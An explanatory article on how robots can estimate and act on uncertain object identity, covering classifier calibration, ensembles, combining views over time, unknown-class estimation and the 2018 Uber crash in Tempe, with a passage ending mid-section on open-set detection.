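# Robot safety decisions when an object's identity is uncertain or unknown

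## What a robot needs from a classifier before it acts

Robots in homes, hospitals and warehouses handle objects that nobody has measured or catalogued in advance. They must estimate what each object is from camera images, because handling that is safe for a ceramic mug can be dangerous for a sealed can. These estimates are sometimes wrong and often uncertain, and the software will eventually encounter a kind of object that its developers never included. Research on robot safety under uncertain object identity covers what estimates the robot needs, how to weigh them against possible harm, and how to keep the motors within the resulting limits. It draws on machine learning, decision theory and control engineering.

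### The cylinder and the hob

A user tells a household robot to put a cylindrical object on a warm hob. The light is poor and no handle is visible. The object may be a mug, a plastic bottle, an aerosol can, or a kind of object that was not in the software's training images. Suppose the software produces the following illustrative figures.

| Candidate | Probability | Likely result on the hob |
|---|---|---|
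| Mug | 80% | The mug gets warm |
| Plastic bottle | 12% | The bottle softens, leaks or melts |
| Aerosol can | 3% | The can may burst and its contents may ignite |
| None of the known classes | 5% | Impossible to say in advance |

A robot that acts on the most probable label puts the object down as if it were a mug. If the probabilities are accurate, it will be right four times out of five, and nearly all the harm will come from the other cases. If a burst can counts as 1,000 times as bad as a melted bottle, the can, with a probability of 3%, accounts for more than 99% of the expected harm from the three named classes.

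The gap in severity is realistic. The European Union's *Council Directive 75/324/EEC* (1975), as amended up to 2018, uses 50 °C as the reference temperature for aerosol cans. A can that holds flammable liquefied gas may reach at most 12 bar at that temperature. For the higher-pressure metal cans, the safety margins together require a bursting pressure of at least 1.8 times the internal pressure at 50 °C. A hob plate can get far hotter than that. Older EU labels included an instruction to keep the can below 50 °C, and *Commission Directive 2013/10/EU* (2013) introduced the warning "May burst if heated".

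A can may rupture near a heat source without touching it. WorkSafe WA, the workplace safety regulator of Western Australia, describes a café kitchen where a can of cooking oil stood on a bench next to lit gas burners. The contents expanded, the base of the can blew out, and the flame ignited the propane and butane inside. Two chefs suffered flash burns and a large window blew outwards. WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Summary No. 1* reports that in August 2022 a can fell into a deep fryer and ruptured, burning a worker on the face and neck. These cases show how bad the outcome can be, but not how often it happens.

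Reliance on a single current label has contributed to a death. In March 2018, an automated test car run by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the car's software had labelled her. The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, it labelled her as a vehicle, then as "other", switched between those two several times, and ended with bicycle, "other" and bicycle again. It never labelled her as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software disregarded the positions it had recorded under the previous one, and so lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. It treated any "other" object as stationary, and counted it as a possible obstacle only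 if it was directly in the car's path.

The labels were one cause among several. The operator was looking away, the company's oversight was poor, and the software suppressed braking by design for one second after detecting an emergency. Still, the design applied the least caution to the objects the software had the least information about.

### What the software outputs

A classifier takes all or part of an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. Often, a last step rescales the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. People then read each number as a class probability, the probability the system gives to the object being in that class. This reading is justified only if the numbers are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the objects labeled "mug" at 80% are mugs.

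An object detector searches the whole image and returns a list of regions, usually boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. Developers normally set a threshold and discard the regions that score below it, so a part of the image with no reported region may be empty or may contain something that scored too low.

Newer systems often replace the fixed output list with a comparison between images and words. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, used CLIP, a model that turns both pictures and text into lists of numbers. Their robot gave each object the category name from a public dataset whose numbers were closest to those of the object's picture. The similarity scores are not probabilities. The procedure also keeps only the closest match, so in the hob example it would pass on "mug" and drop the other 20%.

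Fixed lists and closest matches leave no room for an object that belongs to none of the classes. If the probabilities for can, mug and bottle must add up to one, the classifier has to divide the full total among those three even when the object is a candle in a tin. Adding an unknown class, which covers everything else, solves this by taking part of the total. That part is the unknown probability, which is 5% in the table above.

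### From a label to a possible harm

A class name contains no information about danger, so the robot also needs hazard attributes, which are the properties through which an object can cause or suffer harm, such as sharp, hot, pressurised, fragile or alive. Test designers already treat pressure as an ordinary household hazard. In *GuardianBench* (2026), a set of test scenes for household robots, a pressurised or aerosol container is the direct target of the action in 76 cases, or 5%. That share reflects how the designers built the test and doesn't measure accident rates.

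Whether an attribute matters depends on what the robot does. An aerosol can on a shelf is harmless. *MADRA* (2025), which includes a safety benchmark for robot planning, links its hazard categories to interactions, such as heating a sealed container for explosion and microwaving metal for fire. The loss, a number for how bad an outcome is, therefore depends on both the robot's action and the object's true identity. Placing the can on a hob has a large loss, while placing it on a worktop has a small one.

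Unless a text names another measure, the risk of an action means the average of its possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) uses a similar definition with two qualifications. First, an unwanted outcome counts as harm only if its severity exceeds some threshold, so a smudge on the mug is not a safety matter. Second, "risk" applies only when the probabilities are known. When they are unknown or only partly known, Varshney uses the term "uncertainty" instead, and he defines safety as reducing both risk and uncertainty. The unknown class mostly involves uncertainty, because a 5% probability of "something else" does not include an estimate of what that object would do on a hob.

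Three more terms concern the robot's motion. Clearance is the minimum distance the robot must keep from an object of a given class, and it can depend on what the robot is holding. For example, an empty mug may touch the hob, while an aerosol should perhaps stay half a metre away. A safety filter is a component that changes a proposed command as little as possible to meet a safety condition, such as a clearance. A fallback is what the robot does when it cannot justify the planned action. It may slow down, look again, ask, retreat or stop. Varshney's equivalent for classifiers is the reject option, in which the model gives no label and a person examines the case.

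### Five situations that people confuse

When a robot mishandles an object, an operator may say that the robot "did not recognise it". That description covers at least five different situations, and class probabilities help in only some of them.

The object may be ambiguous between known classes. For example, given an image of a plain metallic cylinder, the classifier might return 50% mug and 45% can. Class probabilities are meant to express this kind of ambiguity, and the robot can use them directly if they are well calibrated.

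The object may belong to no known class, like the candle in a tin. Class probabilities can express this only if the list includes an unknown class and the system has a sound way to estimate that class's probability. Low confidence in the known classes is a poor substitute. Varshney pointed out that a classifier's confidence usually depends on an example's distance from the boundary between two classes, and that this distance means little where the training data had few or no examples. A classifier can therefore assign 99% confidence to "mug" for an unfamiliar object that lies far from the boundary on the mug side.

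A known object may appear in unusual conditions, such as a mug behind steam, upside down, or lit by a blue gas flame. Engineers call this an out-of-distribution input because it is unlike the model's training data, even though the correct label is on the model's list. Class probabilities are an unreliable sign of this problem. They may spread across several labels, which is helpful, or stay high on a wrong one. The pedestrian in Tempe is arguably an example, since the software had a class for pedestrians but she was walking a bicycle in the dark, away from any crosswalk.

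The detector may miss the object altogether. If a clear glass stands on the hob and no region of the image scores above the threshold, the detector's output has no entry for the glass, and so no probability. The robot then needs evidence that doesn't depend on the detector, such as a depth sensor that registers occupied space without identifying what fills it. In the system of Brunke and colleagues, the collision limits and the semantic rules both start from the same segmented objects, so an object that the segmentation step missed would be absent from both.

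A robot may identify an object correctly and still miss its hazard. A classifier can correctly assign a 99% probability to "mug" without detecting that the mug holds boiling water. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) point out that an empty cup and a cup of water need different motions near electronics. In a trial they cite, a controller that ignored the liquid stopped a robot arm carrying water in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. A controller that modelled the liquid took 0.87 seconds and cut the tilt to 5.3 degrees. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) adds the examples of a box too heavy to lift and a hot coffee that nobody should hand to a child. Developers can split a class into "mug, empty" and "mug, full", but this works only if the difference is visible to the camera.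 Where it is not, Tsai and colleagues recommend that the robot treat the unresolved fact as unknown rather than as safe.

### Noise and missing knowledge

Researchers commonly divide uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or chance, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. A grainy image that fits a mug and a can equally well is a case of noise, which a second photograph might resolve but more training would not. The candle in a tin is a case of missing knowledge, and more photographs of it will not supply the missing class. The distinction helps an engineer choose a remedy, but it is hard to measure. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, showed that the popular formulas can be poor estimators of what they are meant to measure. The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment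 for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) cites experiments in which scores designed for noise picked out out-of-distribution inputs about as well as scores designed for missing knowledge. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as whatever more data would remove. Bickford Smith and colleagues instead measure uncertainty by the loss one still expects after choosing the best available action. By that measure, doubt between a mug and a ceramic bowl hardly matters at the hob, while doubt between a mug and a can brings at least the inconvenience of a more cautious action.

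### From camera image to command

The system of Brunke and colleagues runs on a real robot arm and handles every step from image to motion, and one of its kitchen tests resembles the hob example. Cameras record colour and distance. The software divides the images into objects, merges the views into a semantic map (which stores what things are and where they are), and gives each object its single best name. A language model then receives the names of the held object and each nearby object, and identifies unsafe positions, such as a cup of water above a laptop. The system turns each unsafe position into a region that the gripper must not enter. A safety filter built on control barrier functions, which limit commands so that the robot stays in safe states, adjusts the joint velocities to keep the gripper out of those regions.

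In the kitchen, the filter kept the arm from putting a pressurised spray can on a stove. In tabletop trials with a cup of water and some books, the arm broke the semantic rules in 65% of time steps on average with a filter that only prevented collisions, and never with the full filter. These results are good evidence that the full filter enforces its rules. They are much weaker evidence that the system identifies objects correctly, because the trials counted violations of rules that the system had generated from its own labels. If it had labelled the spray can "mug", the arm could have set the can on the stove without a recorded violation.

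A system that keeps its doubts needs a longer chain. For the hob example it looks like this:

| Step | What it hands to the next step |
|---|---|
| Camera and depth sensor | An image with distances |
| Detector | The region and 3D points of each object it finds |
| Classifier, with calibration | A probability for each known class |
| Unknown-class estimate | The same list with a share for "none of these": 80%, 12%, 3%, 5% |
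| Hazard assignment | Attributes for each candidate, such as "pressurised" for the can, and an assumption for the unknown class |
| Risk calculation | A figure for each possible action: use the hob, use the worktop, look again, ask |
| Action choice | A target position with clearances, or a fallback |
| Safety filter and controller | Joint velocities that respect the clearances |

Each step can use only the information it receives. If the classifier outputs only the word "mug", the risk calculation can't include the possibility that the object is a can, and the safety filter will enforce the limits for a mug. The steps also have to be repeated, because the robot sees the object from new angles as it moves. The filter of Brunke and colleagues updated its commands 45 times a second, but it assumed that nothing in the scene moved except what the robot carried. A wrong name in the map would have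 been used in every update.

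## Turning classifier scores into class probabilities

A classifier's raw scores can be negative or greater than one, and the usual way to rescale them into positive shares is softmax. It raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum over all classes:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j))

Here z(k) is the score of class k, exp(z) means e to the power of z, and the sum runs over every class j on the list. Suppose the image of the cylinder near the hob gives scores of 4 for mug, 2 for plastic bottle and 1 for aerosol can. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. They add up to 64.7, so the shares are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

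Nothing in the calculation ties these shares to how often the classifier is right, even though they look like probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of −6, −8 and −9 give the same three shares, although scores that low may mean that the image resembles none of the classes. Researchers use separate out-of-distribution scores for that problem. Training also pushes the shares towards the extremes, because it penalises the network whenever the correct label gets less than the full share. The top shares therefore keep rising even on images that the network already labels correctly. Marques, Zhai and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Overconfidence Problem in Semantic 3D Mapping* that networks trained this way are often overconfident.

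Many object detectors use the sigmoid function instead, which converts each score separately as 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The same scores of 4, 2 and 1 then become 0.98, 0.88 and 0.73, which add up to 2.59. A robot that treated those figures as class probabilities would put the chance of an aerosol can at 73%.

### Measuring calibration

To check a classifier's confidence, engineers run it on labelled test images and sort its predictions into bins by confidence. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of predictions that were right. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

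ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n(b) is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total number of predictions, acc(b) is the share of predictions in the bin that were right, and conf(b) is their average confidence. Suppose 100 predictions fall into two bins. The first has 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.90, and 48 of them are right, so the gap is 0.10. The second has 40 predictions with an average confidence of 0.60, and 26 of them are right, so the gap is 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8%.

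A detector must also locate objects correctly. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, tested two detectors for automated driving, one using cameras and one using lidar, which measures distance with laser light. To measure calibration, they replaced accuracy with precision, the share of reported objects that match a real one, and counted a match when the two centres were within 2 metres of each other. The camera detector's calibration error was 8.6%, but it rose to 27.2% under a stricter measure that gives less credit the further the reported centre is from the real one. A confidence score can therefore be a roughly accurate guide to whether an object is there but a poor guide to where it is, which a robot arm needs to know.

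Detector calibration also leaves out the objects that the detector missed. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) describes this as one of several flaws that Kuzucu and colleagues found in the usual way of evaluating detectors. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) explains that no correction can fix this flaw, because detectors don't output a probability that a region is empty and so there is no number to adjust.

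A low ECE can also be misleading. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), ECE depends on the choice of bins and can be substantially biased. If 80% of the objects in a kitchen are mugs, software that answers "mug, 80%" to every image has an ECE of zero, even though its answer doesn't depend on the object in the image. A second measure, AUROC, can reveal this problem because it is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Software with constant confidence has an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

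### Adjusting the scores with a temperature

Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same number T, the temperature, before softmax. Engineers choose T using labelled images that the network did not train on, usually by finding the value that gives the correct labels the highest overall probability. A temperature above one makes the probabilities more even, and one below one concentrates them on the highest-scoring labels. The ranking of the labels stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

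| Temperature | Mug | Plastic bottle | Aerosol can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 1 (no change) | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

At a temperature of 2, "mug" is still the most probable label, but the aerosol's probability more than triples, and so does its contribution to the risk of using the hob. At a temperature of 0.5, the aerosol's probability falls to about a seventeenth of its original value.

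Temperature scaling requires only one division per score on the robot. Most of the work is in collecting and labelling the images. Two related methods are more flexible. Platt scaling multiplies the score by one number and adds another, while isotonic regression fits a rising step function that maps old confidence values to new ones. Beemelmanns and colleagues compared all three. With one temperature for all classes, the camera detector's error fell only from 8.6% to 7.9%. A separate temperature for each class reduced it to 5.3%, and a separate isotonic curve for each class reduced it to 3.0%. For the lidar detector, the per-class isotonic curves cut the error from 15.5% to 1.9%.

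These gains shrink when conditions change. Beemelmanns and colleagues applied ten kinds of simulated sensor damage and bad weather without refitting the corrections. The camera detector's error with per-class isotonic curves rose from 3.0% to 7.4%. That was still better than the uncorrected detector's 13.0% under the same conditions, but close to its error on clean data. The underlying reason, according to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detection in new environments, is that temperature scaling and related methods assume the labelled images come from the same conditions the robot will later work in.

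Correcting scores with a fitted temperature can do harm. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) applied temperatures fitted on one collection of chest X-rays to another. The temperatures were below one, so they sharpened the scores. Calibration error did not consistently improve, and confidence in wrong answers rose systematically. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) reports a milder case, in which a temperature of 0.63 raised the calibration error of an already well-calibrated drone detector from 0.051 to 0.058. A temperature below one calls for caution in a household robot because it lowers the probability of every unlikely label, including labels for dangerous objects.

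Beemelmanns and colleagues tried to make the correction adapt to changing conditions. Their method measures how closely the detector's internal features for an object resemble those of correctly detected training objects, and lowers the confidence when the resemblance is weak. Under simulated damage and bad weather, this reduced the per-class isotonic error for cameras only slightly, from 7.4% to 7.2%. It helped more when they fitted the corrections in Boston and tested them in Singapore, where the error fell from 5.1% to 3.6%. The more accurate version of the resemblance measure took 9 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card, and a simpler one with nearly the same error took 0.6 milliseconds.

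### Running several networks, or one network several times

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starts. Every network processes the same image, and the software averages their class probabilities. If five networks give the class "aerosol can" probabilities of 1%, 2%, 1%, 30% and 2%, the average is 7.2%, whereas a robot using only the first network would work with 1%. Large disagreement suggests missing knowledge, but agreement is weaker evidence that the networks are right, because networks trained on the same images can share the same mistake. For example, all five may classify a candle in a tin as a mug.

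Monte Carlo dropout gets varied answers from a single network by switching off random parts of it. Developers normally do this only during training, but here the software also does it during use, passing the same image through several times and averaging the results. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes that developers can apply the method to a network they have already trained, but that it often understates the uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge and is sensitive to how much of the network it switches off. In the experiments of *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), going beyond 20 to 30 passes added little.

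In *GroupEnsemble*, Yang, Popović and colleagues (2026) timed the final stage of a detector on a workstation graphics card. It took 10.7 milliseconds per image for a single network, 18.4 for five dropout passes run in parallel, and 53.4 for a five-member ensemble run one member after another. The ensemble also doubled the number of stored parameters, even though its members shared the first stage, and a fully separate ensemble would store more. The safety filter of Brunke and colleagues updates 45 times a second, which leaves about 22 milliseconds per update. A robot with such a filter could still use an ensemble, but its object labels would update less often than its motor commands.

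The table gives calibration errors in percent. The two studies used different data and matching rules, so only figures from the same study are comparable.

| Study and method | Usual conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, single network | 11.8 | 17.1 (fog) |
| The same, Monte Carlo dropout | 10.9 | 14.6 (fog) |
| The same, deep ensemble | 9.8 | 12.1 (fog) |
| Beemelmanns and colleagues, camera detector, no correction | 8.6 | 13.0 (damage and weather) |
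| The same, one temperature per class | 5.3 | 10.3 (damage and weather) |
| The same, one isotonic curve per class | 3.0 | 7.4 (damage and weather) |

In tests by Yang and colleagues, the ensemble in simulated fog was about as well calibrated as the single network in clear air. Beemelmanns and colleagues found no such benefit. On clean camera data, their six-member ensemble had an error of 9.1%, slightly worse than the 8.6% of one uncorrected network, and it detected objects less accurately. They blame the step that groups boxes from different networks by object, because it merged objects that were close together, such as traffic cones.

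Yang and colleagues also found that calibration depended on how boxes were merged. When they gave each merged object the average confidence of its boxes, the calibration error rose to 14.1%, worse than a single network's. The error fell to 10.4% when they instead took the highest confidence and reduced it if few of the passes had found the object. Someone building a robot for crowded kitchen worktops should therefore test the merging step on cups that stand side by side before relying on an ensemble.

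### Confidence from vision-language models

Developers can also apply softmax and a temperature to the similarity scores of models such as CLIP. In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026), CLIP without extra training had an average calibration error of 4.4% over ten benchmarks, with a range of 1.6% to 9.1%. Earlier work found that a temperature fitted to CLIP in one setting works unusually well in others. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports that a temperature fitted on one large photo collection also improved calibration on altered test sets. *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that a temperature fitted with one list of labels still improved calibration with another, which is useful for a robot whose owner adds new objects to the list. However, these results are averages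 for the top label and do not show that the probability given to a rare label is right.

Other vision-language models write their answers as text. A developer can ask such a model to state its confidence, or read the internal probability that the model assigned to each word fragment of its answer. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared the two methods on photographs of food, each with four possible labels, after degrading the images in six ways. The stated confidence of the small model Qwen2-VL-2B averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. Under strong glare, where the model got 13% of answers wrong, the AUROC was 0.69 for stated confidence and 0.91 for internal probability.

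In severe low light, accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, but the stated confidence dropped by only 0.03 and the internal probability by 0.06. A temperature of 0.5, fitted on clear images, cut the calibration error to almost zero on clear images but raised it from 0.65 to 0.76 in severe low light. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the model runs instead of relying on a confidence threshold afterwards. The study is small, with two models and about 100 images per condition, and some comparisons rest on very few mistakes, such as the single one Qwen2-VL made on clear images.

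Training a model to state its confidence more accurately may not make what it states depend on its reasoning. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) reports tests that varied parts of an 8-billion-parameter model's written reasoning and checked whether its stated confidence changed. The model's stated confidence in what it saw hardly changed in about 64% to 73% of cases before calibration training, and in 70% to 79% after.

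Some newer robots use a single model to turn images and instructions directly into motor commands. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) examines how well such models estimate their chance of completing a task. That chance is not a class probability, since a robot may be rightly confident that it can place the can on the hob without knowing what kind of can it is.

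### Checking the rare and dangerous labels

The usual ECE checks only the label with the highest share. In the hob example, it checks the 0.84 for mug and ignores the 0.04 for the aerosol can, which accounts for most of the risk. Rare classes also have little effect on the average. For example, if a classifier is tested on 10,000 objects, including 50 aerosol cans, it might label 30 of the cans "mug" with about 90% confidence. If it also labels 5,000 other objects "mug" at that confidence, the 30 cans change the bin's accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points, so the ECE barely changes even though the classifier mislabelled most of the cans.

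A better test groups objects by the share the classifier gave to the aerosol can, whatever the top label was. Of the objects with an aerosol share of about 4%, about 4 in 100 should be cans. The test needs many objects in each group, because with only 100, anything from 1 to 8 cans would be consistent with a true rate of 4%. With 2,500, the count should fall between about 80 and 120, or 3.2% to 4.8%.

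Engineers should also count how many of the real cans the classifier labelled as something common. *Making Reliable and Flexible Decisions in Long-tailed Classification* (2025) calls this kind of figure the False Head Rate, the share of objects from rare classes that the classifier assigns to common ones. In the imagined test above, with 30 of 50 cans labelled "mug", the rate is at least 60% for cans. Marques and colleagues use a related measure that groups predictions by their true class and gives each class equal weight. It exposes a classifier that always predicts the most common label. However, it doesn't test calibration alone, because it also penalises a well-calibrated 80% for "mug" whenever the object turns out to be the can.

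Both tests need examples of the rare class, which are often missing. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) reports that 69% of the classes in one plant dataset and 90% in a larger wildlife dataset have fewer than 10 test examples. *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (2025) found that overall results can hide errors in individual classes, and that thresholds tuned on common species may not suit rare ones. The rarer species seemed better calibrated, but the study leaves open how reliable the calibration measure is with so few recordings.

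The practical remedy is to photograph dangerous objects deliberately, in many positions and lighting conditions. This makes them more common in the test than in real use, so the engineer has to adjust the probabilities afterwards. Suppose half the test objects are aerosol cans, compared with 1 in 100 in the kitchen. An image that correctly gets a 50% probability of showing an aerosol can in the test should get about 1% in the kitchen, provided the cans look the same in both places.

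If no more examples are available, the engineer can at least calculate how high the error rate could be. If 300 independent objects were labelled "mug" at high confidence and none was a can, the true rate of cans among such objects could still be as high as about 1%. Using 1% in the risk calculation is safer than using zero.

### Combining views over time

A robot that moves around a cylinder can use Bayes' rule to combine the many images it gets. If the cylinder is either a mug or an aerosol can, the rule multiplies the current odds of a mug by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the new image is if the object is a mug than if it is a can. If the odds start even and each image has a ratio of 2, the odds are 2 to 1 after one image and 4 to 1 after two. After ten independent images, they are 1,024 to 1, or a 99.9% probability of a mug.

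Semantic maps apply the same rule to every class at once. The software multiplies the stored probabilities by the new ones and rescales the results to add up to one. The survey *Semantic Visual Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2025) describes this as the dominant approach for detailed 3D maps. In *Place Categorization and Semantic Mapping on a Mobile Robot* (2015), the method removed many brief errors and made the labels much more stable than those from single images.

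The weakness is the assumption that the images are independent. Successive video frames show the same network nearly the same view in the same light. If a reflection makes the can look like a mug in one frame, it probably does so in the next nine. If only two of the ten frames carry independent information, the odds of a mug should be 4 to 1, an 80% probability. Applying Bayes' rule as if all ten were independent lowers the probability of a can from 20% to 0.1%.

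Marques and colleagues give a similar example in which 50 nearby views each favour one class by 0.51 to 0.49, and that class has a probability of 88% in the combined map. In their tests on 100 scanned indoor scenes, correcting the scores for single images hardly improved the map. For one network, the single-image error fell from 0.124 to 0.114, while the map's error fell only from 0.451 to 0.450. When they chose the temperature to suit the map, the map's error fell to 0.176, but the single-image error rose to 0.546. Engineers should therefore measure calibration on the output that the robot uses to decide, which in this case is the map.

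There are several ways to avoid counting the same evidence repeatedly:

- The software can average the probabilities instead of multiplying them. Fifty views at 0.51 then stay at 0.51, but two independent views at 67% also stay at 67%, when Bayes' rule would rightly give 80%.
- It can give each frame less weight. Raising each likelihood ratio to the power of 0.2 makes ten frames count as two. Marques and colleagues built a method that learns such weights from data.
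- It can skip frames that look too similar. The tracking system in *Efficient and accurate object detection with simultaneous classification and tracking* (2020) uses a new view only if its 3D points differ enough from earlier ones, with a threshold that the user sets.
- It can model the dependence directly, as *Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation* (2021) does for several classifiers.

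Averaging was generally among the better methods in tests by Marques and colleagues, and their data clearly show better calibration. They also tried it on a simulated robot that had to find a named object. The robot succeeded in 60.4% of runs with averaging and 59.6% with the standard map. That difference is well within the margin of error, so it is unclear whether the better calibration helped with the task.

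One overconfident frame can also outweigh many less confident ones. If nine independent frames each favour the can at 2 to 1, the combined odds are 512 to 1 for the can. A tenth frame that puts the mug at 99.9% changes the odds to about 2 to 1 for the mug. *Robust Fusion for Bayesian Semantic Mapping* (2023) therefore limits extreme values and gives less weight to frames on which the network's output is uncertain.

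Applying Bayes' rule can also make rare classes seem too unlikely if the software treats the classifier's output as a likelihood, because that output already reflects how common each class was in training. If mugs were 20 times as common as cans in training, the classifier may give odds of 20 to 1 in favor of a mug for an image too blurred to tell them apart. Multiplying the odds from two such images gives 400 to 1, even though neither image provides any evidence about the object. The software should divide out the training frequencies from each frame and apply the class frequencies for the robot's surroundings once.

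### The crash in Tempe

Combining views also requires the software to recognise that they show the same object. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in March 2018 detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software lost the record of her movement each time it changed her label.

| Seconds before impact | Label | What the software predicted or did |
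|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her |
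| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency detected, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | No new label | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The software predicted an object's movement from its past positions and a goal assigned to its label. For a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to follow the lane. At 4.2 seconds, the software had just relabelled the woman as a vehicle, so it had no past positions to use and predicted that she would stay where she was. At 3.9 seconds, the label had not changed, so the software could use her new positions. But it combined them with a vehicle's goal and predicted that she would travel along the lane, although she was walking across it.

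Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. That is why, at 1.5 seconds, it planned to pass to the right of the pedestrian. She kept walking, and 0.3 seconds later the plan no longer worked.

By then, only an emergency manoeuvre could have prevented the collision. Uber defined this as braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or changing the braking force faster than a set limit. Worried about false alarms, Uber had added the one-second suppression of braking to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. After that second, the software was designed to brake up to the limit only if this would avoid the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* gives the impact speed as 39 mph.

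By a rough calculation from Uber's limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph. At that speed it covered 42 metres in just over two seconds, so a correct prediction at 2.5 seconds might have been just early enough for the car to stop without an emergency manoeuvre.

Wrong and unstable labels partly explain this. The NTSB links the software's failure to label her as a pedestrian to the lack of a crosswalk, because the design did not allow for people crossing elsewhere. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* says the software could not label anyone away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian. The NTSB's description is less clear, since it also explains how the software predicted the paths of pedestrians it had identified away from crosswalks.

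The other technical failures came from how Uber's software used the labels. It could have kept a single track of her positions and stored the probabilities for vehicle, bicycle and "other" with it. That would have revealed her sideways movement even with the same unstable labels. The static assumption for unknown objects, the one-second delay and the lack of hard braking for an unavoidable collision were also design choices. Volvo's own emergency braking was also switched off by design whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo justified this by citing possible radar interference and conflicting brake commands.

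Supervision also failed. IEEE Spectrum reports that the operator was looking away from the road for at least the last five seconds, and that police concluded she had probably been streaming a television show. Uber had cut operators from two per car to one in October 2017, and its self-driving division had no formal safety plan. Arizona's oversight committee for self-driving vehicles had met only twice.

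After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. It also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the force of a collision and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through the new software and told the NTSB that it would have identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber's simulation tested all the changes together, so it does not show how much keeping the earlier positions would have helped by itself.

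## Estimating the chance that an object belongs to no known class

A classifier can be well calibrated on the classes it was trained on, such as mugs, bottles and aerosol cans, and still misclassify every candle in a tin if candles aren't one of those classes, because softmax assigns all the probability to the known classes. Temperature scaling doesn't help, since it only moves probability between them. *MetaMax* (2022) cites evidence that the usual calibration methods do poorly when objects from unknown classes appear.

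Open-set recognition is the task of naming known objects and rejecting unknown ones. A robot that weighs risks also needs the probability that an object is unknown, such as the 5% in the hob example. Engineers can compute a novelty score in several ways, but converting that score into a probability also requires an estimate of how common unknown objects are.

### Training an "other" class

The most direct remedy is to add an "other" class and train it on pictures of things outside the list. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, accept this for objects the developers have thought of, but point out that nobody can collect examples of everything else. A network that learned "other" from shoes, plants and toys is unlikely to label a tinned candle "other" if it looks more like a can than like any of those.

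*A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) describes another way to use such background pictures. Training penalties push the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when the object is unknown, and to keep its internal features close to zero. Evenly spread probabilities or weak features then suggest that an object belongs to no known class. The method still works best for objects that resemble the background pictures.

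An object detector also has to distinguish "other" objects from empty background. *NEST* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) traced how three versions of a detector handled 15,704 objects from classes it had not learned. The first version, which had outputs only for 20 known classes, placed a box on 67.3% of these objects and gave every boxed object the name of a known class. It labeled 66% of the trucks it boxed as "car".

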